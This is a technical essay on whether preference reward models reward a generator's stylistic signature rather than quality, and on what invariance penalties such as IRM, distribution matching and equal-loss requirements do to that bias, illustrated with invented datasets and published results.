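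IsoVRM-VR's results show a problem with comparing win rates. It agrees with people on more pairs than VideoReward does (63.5% compared with 56.3%), yet its win rates for Kling and CogVideo are further from people's. All four of its win rates are on the same side of 50% as people's, but further from 50%. We should expect this when the video that the reward model scores higher counts as the winner. In the invented dataset, people prefer S's response 65.2% of the time, partly because their choices are noisy. The true reward has no noise, and when it scores the two responses differently, it scores S's higher 86% of the time. For a fair comparison, we should average the preference probabilities $\sigma(r_1-r_2)$ instead of counting wins. For the true reward, this average is 65.2%, which matches people's rate.

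The same average is also 65.2% for the reward model that uses only S's marker, because training set the marker's bonus to match that number. The comparison therefore can't reveal reliance on a signature when it uses the generators and prompts that supplied the training data. Revealing it requires a generator whose quality doesn't match its signature. If a newcomer writes the marker but is no better than W, the marker-only model predicts a 65.2% win rate against W, when the actual rate is 50%. If a newcomer is as good as S but doesn't write the marker, the model predicts 50%, although people prefer the newcomer to W 65.2% of the time. Sora, which people like and VideoReward underrates, resembles the second newcomer.

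Even then, a discrepancy shows only that the reward model scores the new generator's outputs wrongly. Sora's videos might miss out on a bonus that VideoReward gives to a familiar signature, or they might be good in ways that VideoReward's training data didn't cover. To tell which, we would have to add or remove the suspected signature without changing the rest of the video or text.

PRISM would support a much larger version of this test in text. A researcher could leave out one of its 21 models at a time, train on the rest, and compare the missing model's predicted and actual win rates. This would give 21 deviations instead of four, and it would follow Verhoeven and colleagues' recommendation that benchmarks hold out response models or groups of users. It would also help to check whether the deviations depend on how closely the missing model's style resembles a popular model's, as we would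 expect if the reward model had learned a signature.

### Training on pairs from the same generator

If cross-policy pairs teach a reward model which generators are good, we can try to do without them. The pairs that Li and colleagues constructed make this possible to some extent. They started with a video from one generator, Wan2.2-T2V-A14B, and made a worse counterpart in one of eight ways. Five of these use the same generator on both sides:

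- shuffling segments of the video
- holding frames so that the motion stutters
- regenerating the motion between fixed frames
- changing one attribute in the prompt
- rendering with 8 denoising steps instead of 50.

The other three replace the generator with a weaker one. The original always counts as the better video, so nobody has to label the pairs.

Li and colleagues trained a reward model, IsoVRM-Q2, on 160,000 such pairs and no human preferences. It agreed with people on 71.5% of pairs in VideoGen-RewardBench, 67.9% in GenAI-Bench and 61.2% in MJ-Bench-Video, which has only 116 pairs. When the researchers dropped the three kinds of pair with a weaker generator from the training data, these figures fell to 69.6%, 66.3% and 60.7%. Training on the five same-generator kinds alone therefore gave about nine tenths of the improvement over chance on the two larger benchmarks.

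This result is notable because the benchmarks compare videos from different generators. A constant bonus for one generator cancels out in a same-generator pair, as the offset derivation showed, so a reward model can't learn directly from these pairs that Kling is better than EasyAnimate, though it can learn that people dislike stuttering and videos that don't match the prompt. If EasyAnimate's videos have more of these faults, the reward model will still rank the two generators correctly. Much of the gap between generators must then consist of faults that a reward model can learn about from a single generator's videos, and that part of the gap is a difference in quality.

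Some of these pairs don't strictly come from the same generator, because a model that takes 8 denoising steps is not quite the same policy as one that takes 50. The pairs are also artificial. One video is a deliberately damaged version of the other, so the two usually differ much more than two ordinary samples in a within-policy pair from a preference dataset.

Li and colleagues don't report how the reduced training set does on VBench-2.0. That result would be the most interesting one, because two of the benchmark's generators were absent from VideoReward's training data. With all eight kinds of pair, IsoVRM-Q2 reached 60.1% there, 3.8 points more than VideoReward, and further training on the same pairs raised VideoReward's score by 7.2 points. The same further training raised it by only 0.1 points on VideoGen-RewardBench, whose generators were in VideoReward's training data. The larger gain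 on VBench-2.0 fits the idea that the constructed pairs reduce dependence on familiar generators, but the generator substitutions could have contributed to it.

The advantage may also carry over to reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues used each reward model to train a video generator, and people preferred the generator trained with IsoVRM-Q2 to the one trained with VideoReward in 56.2% of 240 judgments. The difference is suggestive at best, because the comparison covered only 80 prompts, with three judgments each.

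### Rewards for text that a particular model finds likely

Fein and colleagues asked which models would be likely to write a response, rather than which model wrote it, and whether responses a model would be likely to write get higher rewards.

For a language model $m$, they divide the log-probability of a response by its length in bytes:

$$s_m(y\mid x)=\frac{\log P_m(y\mid x)}{\text{bytes}(y)}$$

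This is high for any predictable text, whoever wrote it. To isolate what is special about $m$, they subtract the median of the same quantity over a panel of other language models:

$$\Delta s_m(x,y)=s_m(y\mid x)-\operatorname*{median}_{p\ne m}\,s_p(y\mid x)$$

If a 400-byte answer has a log-probability of $-200$ under Qwen2.5-7B, its log-probability per byte is $-0.50$. If the median over the other models in the panel is $-0.55$, the panel-relative likelihood is $+0.05$, so the answer is more likely under Qwen2.5-7B than under the panel's median model.

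Fein and colleagues used ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They took 2,400 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response, from a dataset whose responses came from 24 models. Then they computed the rank correlation between the panel-relative likelihood and the scores of five reward models. The table gives the average size of the correlation over all ten language models, then the values for four of them.

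| Reward model | Mean size | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.01 | −0.12 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.21 | 0.05 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.17 | −0.12 | −0.01 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.10 | −0.12 | −0.05 |
| DeBERTa | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.01 | 0.16 | −0.23 |

The correlations between reward ranks and a model's style are small on average, between 0.08 and 0.12, but every reward model has at least one of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 in magnitude. Squaring the correlations gives a rough estimate of how much of the variation in reward ranks is associated with a model's style. Fein and colleagues put it at about 1% on average and 4% to 16% for individual models.

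Fein and colleagues describe the rewards as contaminated by style, but the correlations would look much the same if some of these styles belonged to better answers. All five reward models favor text that suits Qwen2.5-7B. The DeBERTa reward model dates from 2023, before Qwen2.5-7B existed, so it can't have learned to recognize that model from its writing. It must be responding to something that such text shares with older text. This could be quality, though DeBERTa measures quality poorly, scoring close to chance on a standard test. It could also be length, which has a correlation of 0.61 with DeBERTa's rewards on the same test. The robustness checks that Fein and colleagues list change the type of correlation, the normalization and the panel, but none of them holds quality or length fixed.

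In Fein and colleagues' results, reward models don't consistently favor the style of the language model they started from, though they cite *RewardBench 2* (2026) for a slight preference of this kind. Skywork-Qwen-8B, which started from Qwen3-8B, has a correlation of 0.06 with the style of Qwen3-8B and 0.17 with that of Llama-3.1-8B.

Another problem is that Fein and colleagues correlate scores across prompts, although Bradley-Terry training leaves the general level of the scores free to vary from prompt to prompt. If a reward model scored answers about cooking higher than answers about law, and Qwen2.5-7B were better at predicting text about cooking than about law, this alone would produce a positive correlation, even if the reward model never preferred the more Qwen-like of two answers to the same question. They make a similar point about length. An earlier correction method reduced the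 correlation between reward and length across prompts from 0.316 to 0.037, but slightly raised the average correlation within prompts. For style, the fix would be to correlate the difference in likelihood between the two responses to a prompt with the difference in their scores.

Again, a comparison with human judgments is missing. Each prompt in the dataset comes with a preferred response, so one could check whether Qwen-like responses are also preferred more often in the labels, and by how much.

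Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, made this kind of comparison for individual features of text. GPT-4o wrote all the responses, so the generator stayed the same. A language model then rewrote them to add length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness, and both people and preference models chose between the two versions. The models preferred the version with lists 89.5% of the time, but people liked the lists too, so the reward models disagreed with the majority of people on only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half. Across all five features, the average correlation between the feature and people's choices was −0.12, compared with +0.36 for a reward model's choices. Measuring the reward models alone could not have shown that they disagreed with people more often about jargon than about lists.

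### Why one correction may not remove it

Some biases have a simple remedy. Fein and colleagues average a reward model's internal activations (the numbers it computes just before the score) over long correct answers and over short correct answers. The difference between the two averages gives a direction that represents length. They subtract each response's component along that direction before computing its score. On grade-school mathematics, this raised the share of verbose correct answers that AllenAI-Llama-8B scored above incorrect ones from 56.2% to 75.5%, while the share for concise correct answers hardly changed.

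They class sensitivity to a model's style as resistant to this treatment. They argue that style is entangled with content and comes from several sources that depend on the prompt, so no single direction can represent it for every prompt. For example, GPT-4 mentions its last update in answers about current events, but it has different habits in poems, where that remark would be out of place. A direction that captures both habits may also capture some of what makes the answers good.

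The evidence for this is weaker than for the successful corrections. Fein and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect each bias from the activations, removed the direction it found, and then trained another. They report AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For length, the first classifier's AUC was 0.84 for DeBERTa and above 0.99 for the other four reward models. For style, it ranged from 0.66 to 0.85, which suggests that a single direction captures style only partly.

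But after Fein and colleagues removed one direction, the AUC fell to between 0.53 and 0.62 for style and between 0.51 and 0.77 for length, so on average less linear information was left about style than about length. If style were spread over many directions, a second classifier should have found more of it. What remains may be nonlinear, or these activations may simply contain little information about style. Fein and colleagues don't report what happens to the rewards after the style direction is removed, which would be the most direct test of whether the bias resists removal.

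## Requiring the same prediction rule under every policy

Someone must identify a bias before it can be removed from a reward model's activations, but training for invariance requires only a record of which policy wrote each response. Under conditional invariance, the same score difference implies the same preference probability under every policy.

### A penalty for pairs

The standard way to train for this is invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced. IRM splits a predictor into a representation, which turns the input into features, and a classifier, which turns the features into a prediction. The representation is acceptable if the same classifier is optimal in every environment. For the usual classification losses, this means that a given feature value has the same average label in every environment where it occurs. In a reward model, the feature is the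 score difference $D=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$.

Searching for such a representation directly is hard, because checking each candidate means solving a new training problem in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues instead fix the classifier to be multiplication by $w=1$ and check whether a slightly different $w$ would reduce the loss in any environment.

For preference pairs, let $z$ be 1 if people prefer $y_1$ and 0 if they prefer $y_2$. With all score differences multiplied by $w$, the loss in environment $e$ is

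$$L_e(w)=\mathbb{E}_e\big[-z\log\sigma(wD)-(1-z)\log(1-\sigma(wD))\big]$$

Its derivative at $w=1$ is $-\mathbb{E}_e[(z-\sigma(D))\,D]$, so the training objective becomes

$$\sum_e L_e(1)+\lambda\sum_e\Big(\mathbb{E}_e\big[(z-\sigma(D))\,D\big]\Big)^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that the reward model puts one response exactly 1 point ahead in every pair from some environment, but people prefer that response only 60% of the time. The derivative's size is then $0.731-0.6=0.131$, and the penalty is 0.017. Swapping the two responses in a pair changes the signs of both factors, so the order in which the dataset lists them doesn't matter.

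The penalty is weaker than conditional invariance. It measures only whether scaling all the score differences by the same factor would reduce the loss, so a reward model that is overconfident on some pairs and underconfident on others can have zero penalty. The penalty is also zero for a reward model that gives every response the same score, so only the ordinary loss rules out such a model.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on colored images of handwritten digits, where the task was to tell low digits from high ones. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, which limited accuracy from shape alone to 75%. The color agreed with the label in 80% of the images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images. Pooled training reached 87.4% accuracy on the training environments and 17.1% on the test images. IRM gave up some training accuracy by not relying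 on color, reaching 70.8%, but still reached 66.9% on the test images.

### Why a better policy has no penalty

A reward model that satisfies this requirement can still score one policy far above another. Suppose that the Bradley-Terry model is right and that the label depends on the generator only through the text. For any given pair of texts, the true reward difference $D^*$ then predicts the average label exactly, whichever policies wrote them:

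$$\mathbb{E}[z\mid x,y_1,y_2,e]=\sigma(D^*)$$

Averaging over the labels of each pair first, and then over the pairs, gives

$$\mathbb{E}_e\big[(z-\sigma(D^*))\,D^*\big]=\mathbb{E}_e\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}[z\mid x,y_1,y_2,e]-\sigma(D^*)\big)\,D^*\Big]=0$$

The inner bracket is zero for every pair, so the penalty is zero no matter how often each pair occurs. In the invented dataset with the strong policy S and the weak policy W, S's average true reward is 0.8 points higher and S wins 65.2% of the time, but the true reward has zero penalty. If S always wrote good responses and W always wrote bad ones, the gap would be 2 points and the penalty would still be zero. Equal-loss penalties don't have this property.

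Real preference data can violate both of the proof's assumptions. In orca_dpo_pairs, which model generated a response determines its label. If S won every cross-policy pair because labels were assigned this way, the true reward would have a penalty of about 0.0007, because it would confidently predict some wins for W that never happen. A reward model that ignored quality and gave S's marker a 10-point bonus would have a lower penalty, about 0.0000002.

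Uneven label noise also causes trouble. Suppose that pairs from S are harder to judge, and one label in ten is reversed. People then choose a good response over a bad one 80.5% of the time instead of 88.1%. The true reward differences are too large for this environment and incur a penalty of 0.0024 there. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) raises a similar concern about applying IRM to preference training, since the reward signal may be more reliable in some contexts than in others. Differences between raters have the same effect. PRISM's within-policy pairs for a given model come only from people who had just rated that model highest, so both the raters and the texts differ between environments.

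Preferences may also not follow any single reward. Suppose people prefer response A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. No scores can reproduce all three results, so the best-fitting scores depend on which comparisons the policies supply. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses this dependence to argue for a preference model, which takes both responses and predicts the winner directly. A perfectly fitted preference model doesn't depend on the policy that generated the data, whereas a reward model does.

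### Offsets and markers that escape the penalty

An offset between policies doesn't change the penalty on within-policy pairs, because the penalty depends on the scores only through $D$, where the offset cancels. Suppose a reward model matches the true reward except that it gives every response from S an unearned extra point. Its penalty is exactly zero on pairs from S or from W, but 0.037 on cross-policy pairs. The environments therefore have to include cross-policy pairs.

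Even that may not be enough. The reward model that uses only S's marker gives it a bonus of 0.629, which exactly predicts S's 65.2% win rate in cross-policy pairs. The marker never varies within a policy, so every score difference there is zero. This reward model doesn't measure quality, yet its penalty is zero in all three environments. It is also conditionally invariant, because a response always has a 50% chance of winning when the scores are equal and a 65.2% chance when it leads by 0.629.

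A third policy can expose it. If that policy writes the marker but is no better than W, the marked response wins only half of the pairs between them, and a bonus of 0.629 incurs a penalty of 0.009 on those pairs. Only a bonus of zero avoids a penalty in both pairings. UltraFeedback provides this kind of evidence because it includes models of different sizes from the same series. Where pooled training would learn an average bonus, a strict invariance requirement would remove it.

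Within-policy pairs can also do this if the marker is less reliable. In the earlier case, S writes the marker in 90% of its responses and W in 10%, and there are equal numbers of within-policy and cross-policy pairs. If each kind of pair is treated as an environment, the best bonus for a reward model whose only input is the marker is 0 within policies and 0.61 across them, and pooled training settles on 0.50. At that bonus, the two derivatives are equal in size (0.011) and opposite in sign. The penalties add up to only 0.0002, about a tenth of the penalty that the true reward incurred from uneven labeling noise.

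Because the penalty is so small, $\lambda$ has to reach about 130 before the best solution gives the marker almost no weight. Below that value, the penalty pushes the bonus up slightly, toward 0.55, because the marker varies much more often in the cross-policy pairs, so the bonus that best fits those pairs has more influence. Above it, training might still not find the better solution. Bonuses between about 0.2 and 0.5 have larger penalties than 0.55 does, so small training steps that start from the pooled solution would stop near 0.55 however large $\lambda$ is. This is a simple case of the non-convexity that Arjovsky and colleagues warn about, where the penalty can have several local minima.

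### When pooled training has the same target

The colored-digit experiment makes pooled training look worse for preference data than it should. Each digit's color was chosen to match a label that was already set, so the color contained information about the label that the shape did not. With preferences, people judge texts that have already been written, so given the full text, the generator's identity adds no information about their judgment.

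*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares pooled training with IRM in both situations. It proves that under covariate shift the two methods converge on the same predictor, the average label given the input. The proof is for squared error, and it assumes that the class of models contains this predictor and that every environment covers all possible inputs. The paper reports a similar result for the classification loss.

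IRM doesn't need less data than pooled training either. The paper's bound for pooled training grows with $\log(2N/\delta)$, where $N$ is the number of candidate models and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. The bound for IRM grows with $\log(4N/\delta)$, provided $N is large enough that the penalty's own data requirement doesn't dominate. With a million candidates and a 5% chance of failure, IRM's bound is about 4% higher.

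They confirmed this with new versions of the colored digits. In one, they gave each image a random color, kept its correct label, and then selected images so that color and label usually agreed. This resembles preference data in which a style correlates with quality only because of which models supplied the responses. Pooled training and IRM did about equally well. In another version, a hidden variable affected both color and label. Pooled training got 70% of the test images wrong, and IRM got 45% wrong, which is only slightly better than guessing.

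Arjovsky and colleagues reach much the same view in the dialogue that closes their paper. They expect the rule from input to label to be stable in most supervised learning, because people produce labels by looking at the input. They therefore expect pooled training to have a good chance of succeeding, except when the environments' inputs don't overlap, there is too little data, or the model has too little capacity.

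Reward modeling plausibly has all three problems. Policies write very different texts, human labels are expensive, and Ackermann and colleagues attribute overoptimization to reward models that can't represent the true reward. The case for IRM therefore rests on these problems. The generator's identity changes how an imperfect measure of quality scores a given pair, even though it doesn't change which response people prefer.

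### Losing a real aspect of quality

Unfortunately, the same imperfection can make the penalty act against quality. Return to the reward model that classifies responses as good or bad with 80% accuracy, and suppose that this classification is its only feature. S writes good responses 80% of the time, so many of the responses that look bad are really good. In W's case, most of the responses that look bad really are bad. The same classification therefore means different things for the two policies:

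| Within-policy pairs from | Response that looks good wins | Best weight for looking good |
|---|---|---|
| S | 66.8% | 0.70 |
| W | 72.3% | 0.96 |

Pooled training on equal numbers of these pairs gives a weight of 0.83, which is slightly wrong but still useful for both policies. Only a weight of zero removes the penalty in both environments. Once $\lambda$ exceeds roughly 330, the best solution gives the classification almost no weight. The reward model would then be invariant but useless, because it would score nearly all responses alike.

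The penalty treats this feature like a signature because it responds to how much a feature's best weight varies across policies. The best weight for an imperfect measure of real quality will usually vary somewhat. In these examples, the quality feature survives a stronger penalty than the marker does. That leaves some room to choose a suitable $\lambda$, but how much room in practice depends on the features and the policies.

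Sometimes dropping a relevant feature is the right choice. In the earlier example about length, the straight line fitted to answers of 40 and 80 words rises by 0.032 points per word, although the ideal length is 100 words. If a second policy writes answers of 120 and 160 words, people prefer its shorter answers, and the line fitted to them falls by 0.032 points per word. The only line that suits both policies is flat. It ignores length, the only thing that matters here, but it doesn't reward a later policy for writing 200 words. Arjovsky and colleagues give a similar example, in which the label is the square of the input and the only invariant linear rule predicts zero. They recommend reducing the penalty when the model's capacity is low.

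If a feature's weight varies in size but is positive under every known policy, dropping the feature discards information that would probably help with the next policy. If the weight's sign changes between policies, any fixed weight will be harmful under at least one of them. The squared derivative doesn't distinguish these cases in principle, although a change of sign usually produces a larger penalty.

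### When the penalty should help

Requiring the same prediction rule is most useful when a signature varies within each policy and its link to preference differs between policies. Suppose that half of each policy's responses are good. Policy A writes "I have checked this" in 90% of its good responses and 10% of its bad ones, while policy B does so in 80% and 20%. Among pairs that differ in the phrase, the response with it wins 80.5% of the time for A and 72.8% for B. The best-fitting reward bonuses for the phrase are 1.42 for A and 0.99 for B. Training on both policies' data would pick a bonus between them, and reinforcement learning would then produce a policy that claims to have checked everything. A strong enough invariance penalty would remove the bonus if the reward model had steadier evidence of quality to use instead.

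This requires enough policies to show that the link between a habit and answer quality is unstable. Suppose that A's better answers often have lists and sometimes have caveats, and the reverse is true of B's. The best bonus for either habit alone differs between the two policies. But if the pattern is exactly symmetrical, giving both habits the same bonus works equally well for A and B, and a bonus of the right size incurs no penalty. Revealing the problem would require a third policy whose good answers show neither habit.

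*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves a general version of this for linear predictors with unlimited data and normally distributed features, some of which have a varying link to the label. IRM finds the predictor that ignores the varying features only if there are more environments than such features. With fewer environments, some predictor that uses the varying features satisfies the requirement and has a lower loss, so IRM selects it. PRISM has 21 generators and UltraFeedback has 17, and language models could easily differ in style in more ways than that. Pairings of generators add environments, but they reuse the same policies and so probably add less information than their number suggests.

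Rosenfeld and colleagues also construct a flexible predictor that ignores the varying features on inputs close to the training data but behaves like a predictor trained on pooled data elsewhere. When there are many varying features, its penalty is tiny, so it would be hard to distinguish from the ideal predictor using the training data. In an environment far enough from the training environments, it makes the same predictions as the pooled predictor on nearly every input. The construction proves that a low penalty doesn't guarantee that a predictor will ignore the varying features in new environments, but it doesn't show that a neural network would learn this solution.

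### Experiments with reward functions

A limited search of research preprints found no experiment that tests this idea directly by applying the penalty to a language reward model with generating policies as environments, though one may exist.

The closest work on language models, *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), requires marginal invariance instead. It trains a reward model on labeled data from one domain while making the distribution of its internal features similar on that domain and an unlabeled one, without comparing what the features predict. *Invariant Policy Optimization* (2020) and *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (2023) apply IRM to agents themselves. They train policies to generalize across environments and don't learn a reward model from preferences.

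The closest precedent comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations of a task. In *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) treated different experts as environments and added the IRM penalty. They were concerned that pooling the demonstrations would teach the reward function to favor whatever the most common expert happened to do.

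They first tried this in a small grid where an agent had to travel from one corner to the opposite corner. Three groups of experts took different paths, and one group supplied most of the demonstrations. The ordinary reward function overfitted the demonstrated paths. With the penalty, the reward function reflected all three routes, and a stronger penalty improved it further. This result comes from comparing reward maps visually, but it illustrates the intended effect well.

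The larger experiment used five simulated robots that had to learn to move. Ovinnikov and colleagues varied the demonstrations by adding noise to some of the expert's actions. They learned a reward function, changed the robot's physics, and trained a new policy from scratch on the learned reward. The table gives the new policies' average true reward for two of the robots after a change in body mass. AIRL, GAIL and MEIRL are existing ways to learn the reward function. The smoothness penalty is a general-purpose alternative that stops the reward from changing too sharply between similar inputs.

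| Method | Robot | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL | Walker2d | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| AIRL | Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| GAIL | Walker2d | 328 | 553 | 1,173 |
| GAIL | Hopper | 1,638 | 1,832 | 2,637 |
| MEIRL | Walker2d | 169 | 917 | 2,520 |
| MEIRL | Hopper | 3 | 1,045 | 2,351 |

The invariance penalty usually did best, and with GAIL and MEIRL it had the highest average for all five robots. But with AIRL, the smoothness penalty alone produced most of that improvement on Walker2d and slightly more improvement than the invariance penalty on Hopper. Some of the benefit would probably come from any restraint on an overfitted reward function. Results also varied a lot between training runs. During the original training, before any change in the physics, the invariance penalty made no significant difference.

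Ovinnikov and colleagues also chose the penalty strength separately for each robot, from values between 0.1 and 100, and they say this dependence on the task is the method's main limitation. In a simulator, researchers can compare penalty strengths by measuring the true reward of the resulting policies. For a language model, people would have to judge responses from each newly trained policy, and an invariant reward model is supposed to reduce the need for those labels.

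There is a deeper difference from preference data. In the version used for the grid, Ovinnikov and colleagues show that the penalty for each expert equals

$$\big\|\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\varphi]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[\varphi]\big\|^2$$

where $\varphi$ stands for the learned features of a demonstration and the second average comes from the trajectories that the learned reward predicts. The second average is the same for every expert. The penalty can therefore be zero for all of them only if all the experts have the same average features, and so the same average learned reward. That is reasonable under their assumption that every expert performs the task nearly optimally. Language models with a quality gap violate it, so this form of the penalty would count the better model's advantage as a failure of invariance. The pairwise penalty avoids the problem because it compares predictions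 with preference labels, which demonstrations don't have.

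## Requiring the same scores or the same loss under every policy

Ovinnikov and colleagues' penalty gives every expert the same average features, which is a form of marginal invariance. Under marginal invariance, a reward model's scores, or the features behind them, have the same distribution whichever policy wrote the responses. This is easy to impose because it requires only the responses and a record of which policy wrote each one, not preference labels. But without labels, the penalty can't separate higher scores due to a policy's signature from higher scores due to better responses.

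### Two ways to equalize distributions

One way to encourage invariance is to add a small classifier that takes the reward model's features as input and predicts which policy wrote the response. Developers train the classifier to predict the policy accurately, while training the rest of the network to make those predictions less accurate. They usually do both at once through gradient reversal, which flips the sign of the classifier's gradient before it reaches the features. If this works, the classifier ends up no more accurate than always predicting the most common policy.

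The adversarial training would distort even the true reward, because the true reward carries information about which policy generated a response, and the training is designed to remove that information. In the invented dataset, half the responses come from the strong policy S and half from the weak policy W. Suppose the classifier sees only each response's true reward, and guesses S for every good response and W for every bad one. S writes good responses 80% of the time and W writes bad ones 60% of the time, so the classifier is right 70% of the time.

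The other common method adds a penalty called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is the largest difference between a function's averages under two distributions, over a chosen family of functions. With linear functions of the score, the squared MMD is the squared gap between the two policies' average scores, which is $0.8^2=0.64$ for the true reward. With a richer family, such as one built from a Gaussian kernel, the MMD also reflects spread and shape, and it is zero only if the distributions are identical.

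A brief literature search found no reward model trained against a classifier that predicts which policy generated a response. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits the features into a part that should determine preference and a remainder, then uses gradient reversal to remove information about the reward, rather than the policy, from the remainder.

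### What equal averages cost

Suppose that a reward model knows the quality of every response in the invented dataset and also detects S's marker. It can give both policies an average score of zero with

$$r=\text{quality}-0.8\times\text{marker}-0.8$$

where quality is 2 or 0, and the marker is 1 for S's responses and 0 for W's. S's average is then $1.6-0.8-0.8=0$ and W's is $0.8-0.8=0$. The constant at the end doesn't affect any prediction, but the marker's negative weight changes every prediction about a cross-policy pair:

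| S's response | W's response | People prefer S's response | Equalized reward model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | bad | 88.1% | 76.9% |
| same quality | same quality | 50% | 31.0% |
| bad | good | 11.9% | 5.7% |

Overall, it predicts that S wins 51.0% of these pairs, but S actually wins 65.2%. The loss rises from 0.510 to 0.566, which erases about 30% of the true reward's improvement over guessing.

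The reward model's accuracy, however, stays at 71.3%. A deduction of 0.8 points is too small to reverse a 2-point difference in quality, so it only decides ties, where any choice is right half the time. A benchmark that counts correct choices would therefore not reveal the damage. Within-policy pairs would not reveal it either, because the deduction cancels there. If the training data contained only within-policy pairs, equalizing the averages would not worsen the fit to the training data, and the penalty would set the unknown offset between S and W as if they were equally good.

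During reinforcement learning, a response now gets 0.8 more points if it leaves out the marker, regardless of quality. If a version of S leaves the marker out of 1% of its responses, training with $\beta=0.1$ multiplies the odds of leaving it out by $e^8$, about 3,000, and the share rises to 97%. In this dataset that does no harm, since people don't care about the marker. But a real reward model would lower S's scores through whatever features best separate S from W, and these may include things that make S better, such as naming the right president. Reinforcement learning would then reward S for dropping them.

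A penalty on the gap between averages pushes the marker's weight below zero at any strength, though a weaker penalty pushes it less far. The IRM penalty doesn't do this, because it is zero for the true reward. If we multiply the squared gap by only 0.1 and hold the weight on quality fixed, the best weight for the marker is −0.43.

Requiring equal averages is also the mildest version of the requirement. If the whole distribution must match, the only solution on the invented dataset is to give every response the same score, which makes the loss 0.693. S's scores take one value 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, while W's take those values 40% and 60% of the time, so the distributions match only if the two values are equal. Real texts vary more, so a real reward model can also meet the requirement by scoring each response by its rank among the same policy's responses. A typical Flan-T5-XXL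 answer would then score as high as a typical GPT-4 answer.

The requirement is reasonable when two policies write equally good answers in different styles. The true reward already meets it in that case, and matching the policies' scores keeps the style that identifies each policy from affecting them. But someone has to know in advance that the policies are equally good, which is what the reward model was supposed to estimate.

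### A lower bound on the error

The same conflict appears in domain adaptation, where a model learns from labeled data in one domain (the source) and must work in another (the target) for which it has no labels. A popular approach is to learn features whose distribution is the same in both. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove that this forces errors when the labels occur in different proportions. Let $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_T$ be the error rates in the source and the target. Then

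$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T\;\ge\;\tfrac12\Big(d(Y_S,Y_T)-d(Z_S,Z_T)\Big)^2$$

where $d$ is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. It compares the two domains' labels $Y$ and their features $Z$. The bound holds when the labels differ at least as much as the features do.

Predictions depend only on the features, so if the features have the same distribution in both domains, the predicted labels do too. But the real labels occur in different proportions in the two domains, so some predictions must be wrong.

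We can apply this to S and W by labeling each response good or bad. The distance between their label distributions is 0.353, so if the features match perfectly, the two error rates must add up to at least 6.2%. Direct counting raises this minimum to 40%, because a model that calls a share $p$ of each policy's responses good is wrong about at least $|0.8-p|$ of S's responses and $|0.4-p|$ of W's, and these always add up to at least 40%. Zhao and colleagues say their bound isn't necessarily the tightest.

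The theorem mostly does not apply to preference pairs. It assumes that the input determines a yes-or-no label, but preferences are noisy. More importantly, if a dataset lists the two responses in random order, the first is preferred half the time in every environment, whether the pair comes from S, from W or from both. The label proportions are therefore equal, and the lower bound is zero. So the theorem applies to features of single responses that each have their own label, such as a participant's rating in PRISM. It is not a reason to reject a penalty on the features of whole pairs.

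Matching whole pairs would still penalize the true reward. Quality differences are rarest in pairs from S and most common in cross-policy pairs, so the true score differences are distributed differently across environments.

Equal label proportions don't make matched features safe either. Zhao and colleagues construct two domains in which one rule classifies everything correctly, then shift the inputs so that the domains coincide exactly. After the shift, every input that should get a 1 in one domain should get a 0 in the other, so any classifier's error rates on the two domains add up to 100%. Similarly, even if S and W were equally good, a network could match their features by treating S's careful answers like W's careless ones. Labels from both policies would expose the mistake, but developers have no labels for a policy that reinforcement learning has only just produced.

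Zhao and colleagues trained networks with gradient reversal to transfer between three sets of digit images whose label proportions differ. Accuracy on the target set rose within about ten iterations, then slowly declined while accuracy on the source set kept improving. The theorem gives reason to expect this, although a slow decline could have other causes.

Work on domain adaptation reaches similar conclusions. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) finds that reducing the discrepancy between domains shrinks the set of available predictors and makes predictions worse, sometimes more in one domain than in the other. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls learning invariant features "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ, and proposes matching the features separately within each label.

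### Equal loss punishes consistency

An equal-loss requirement uses preference labels to check that the reward model predicts preferences equally well under every policy. It is usually enforced by penalizing the variance of the losses across policies. The intuition is that a model relying on a policy's signature will do well where the signature predicts preferences and badly elsewhere.

Some pairs are harder to predict than others, even for a perfect reward model. The true reward's loss is 0.588 on pairs from S and 0.536 on pairs from W, and no reward model can do better on either. A reward model can therefore equalize the losses only by doing worse on pairs from W.

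A reward model could equalize the losses by scoring W's good responses only 0.76 points above its bad ones instead of 2, which makes it underconfident, or 3.8 points above, which makes it overconfident. Either way, its loss on W's pairs rises to 0.588. Giving every response the same score also equalizes the losses, at 0.693.

Requiring equal loss does more harm as policies improve. If a policy writes good responses 95% of the time, the two responses differ in quality in only 9.5% of its pairs, and the true reward's loss over all its pairs is 0.662. The requirement would force the reward model to predict every other policy's pairs that badly.

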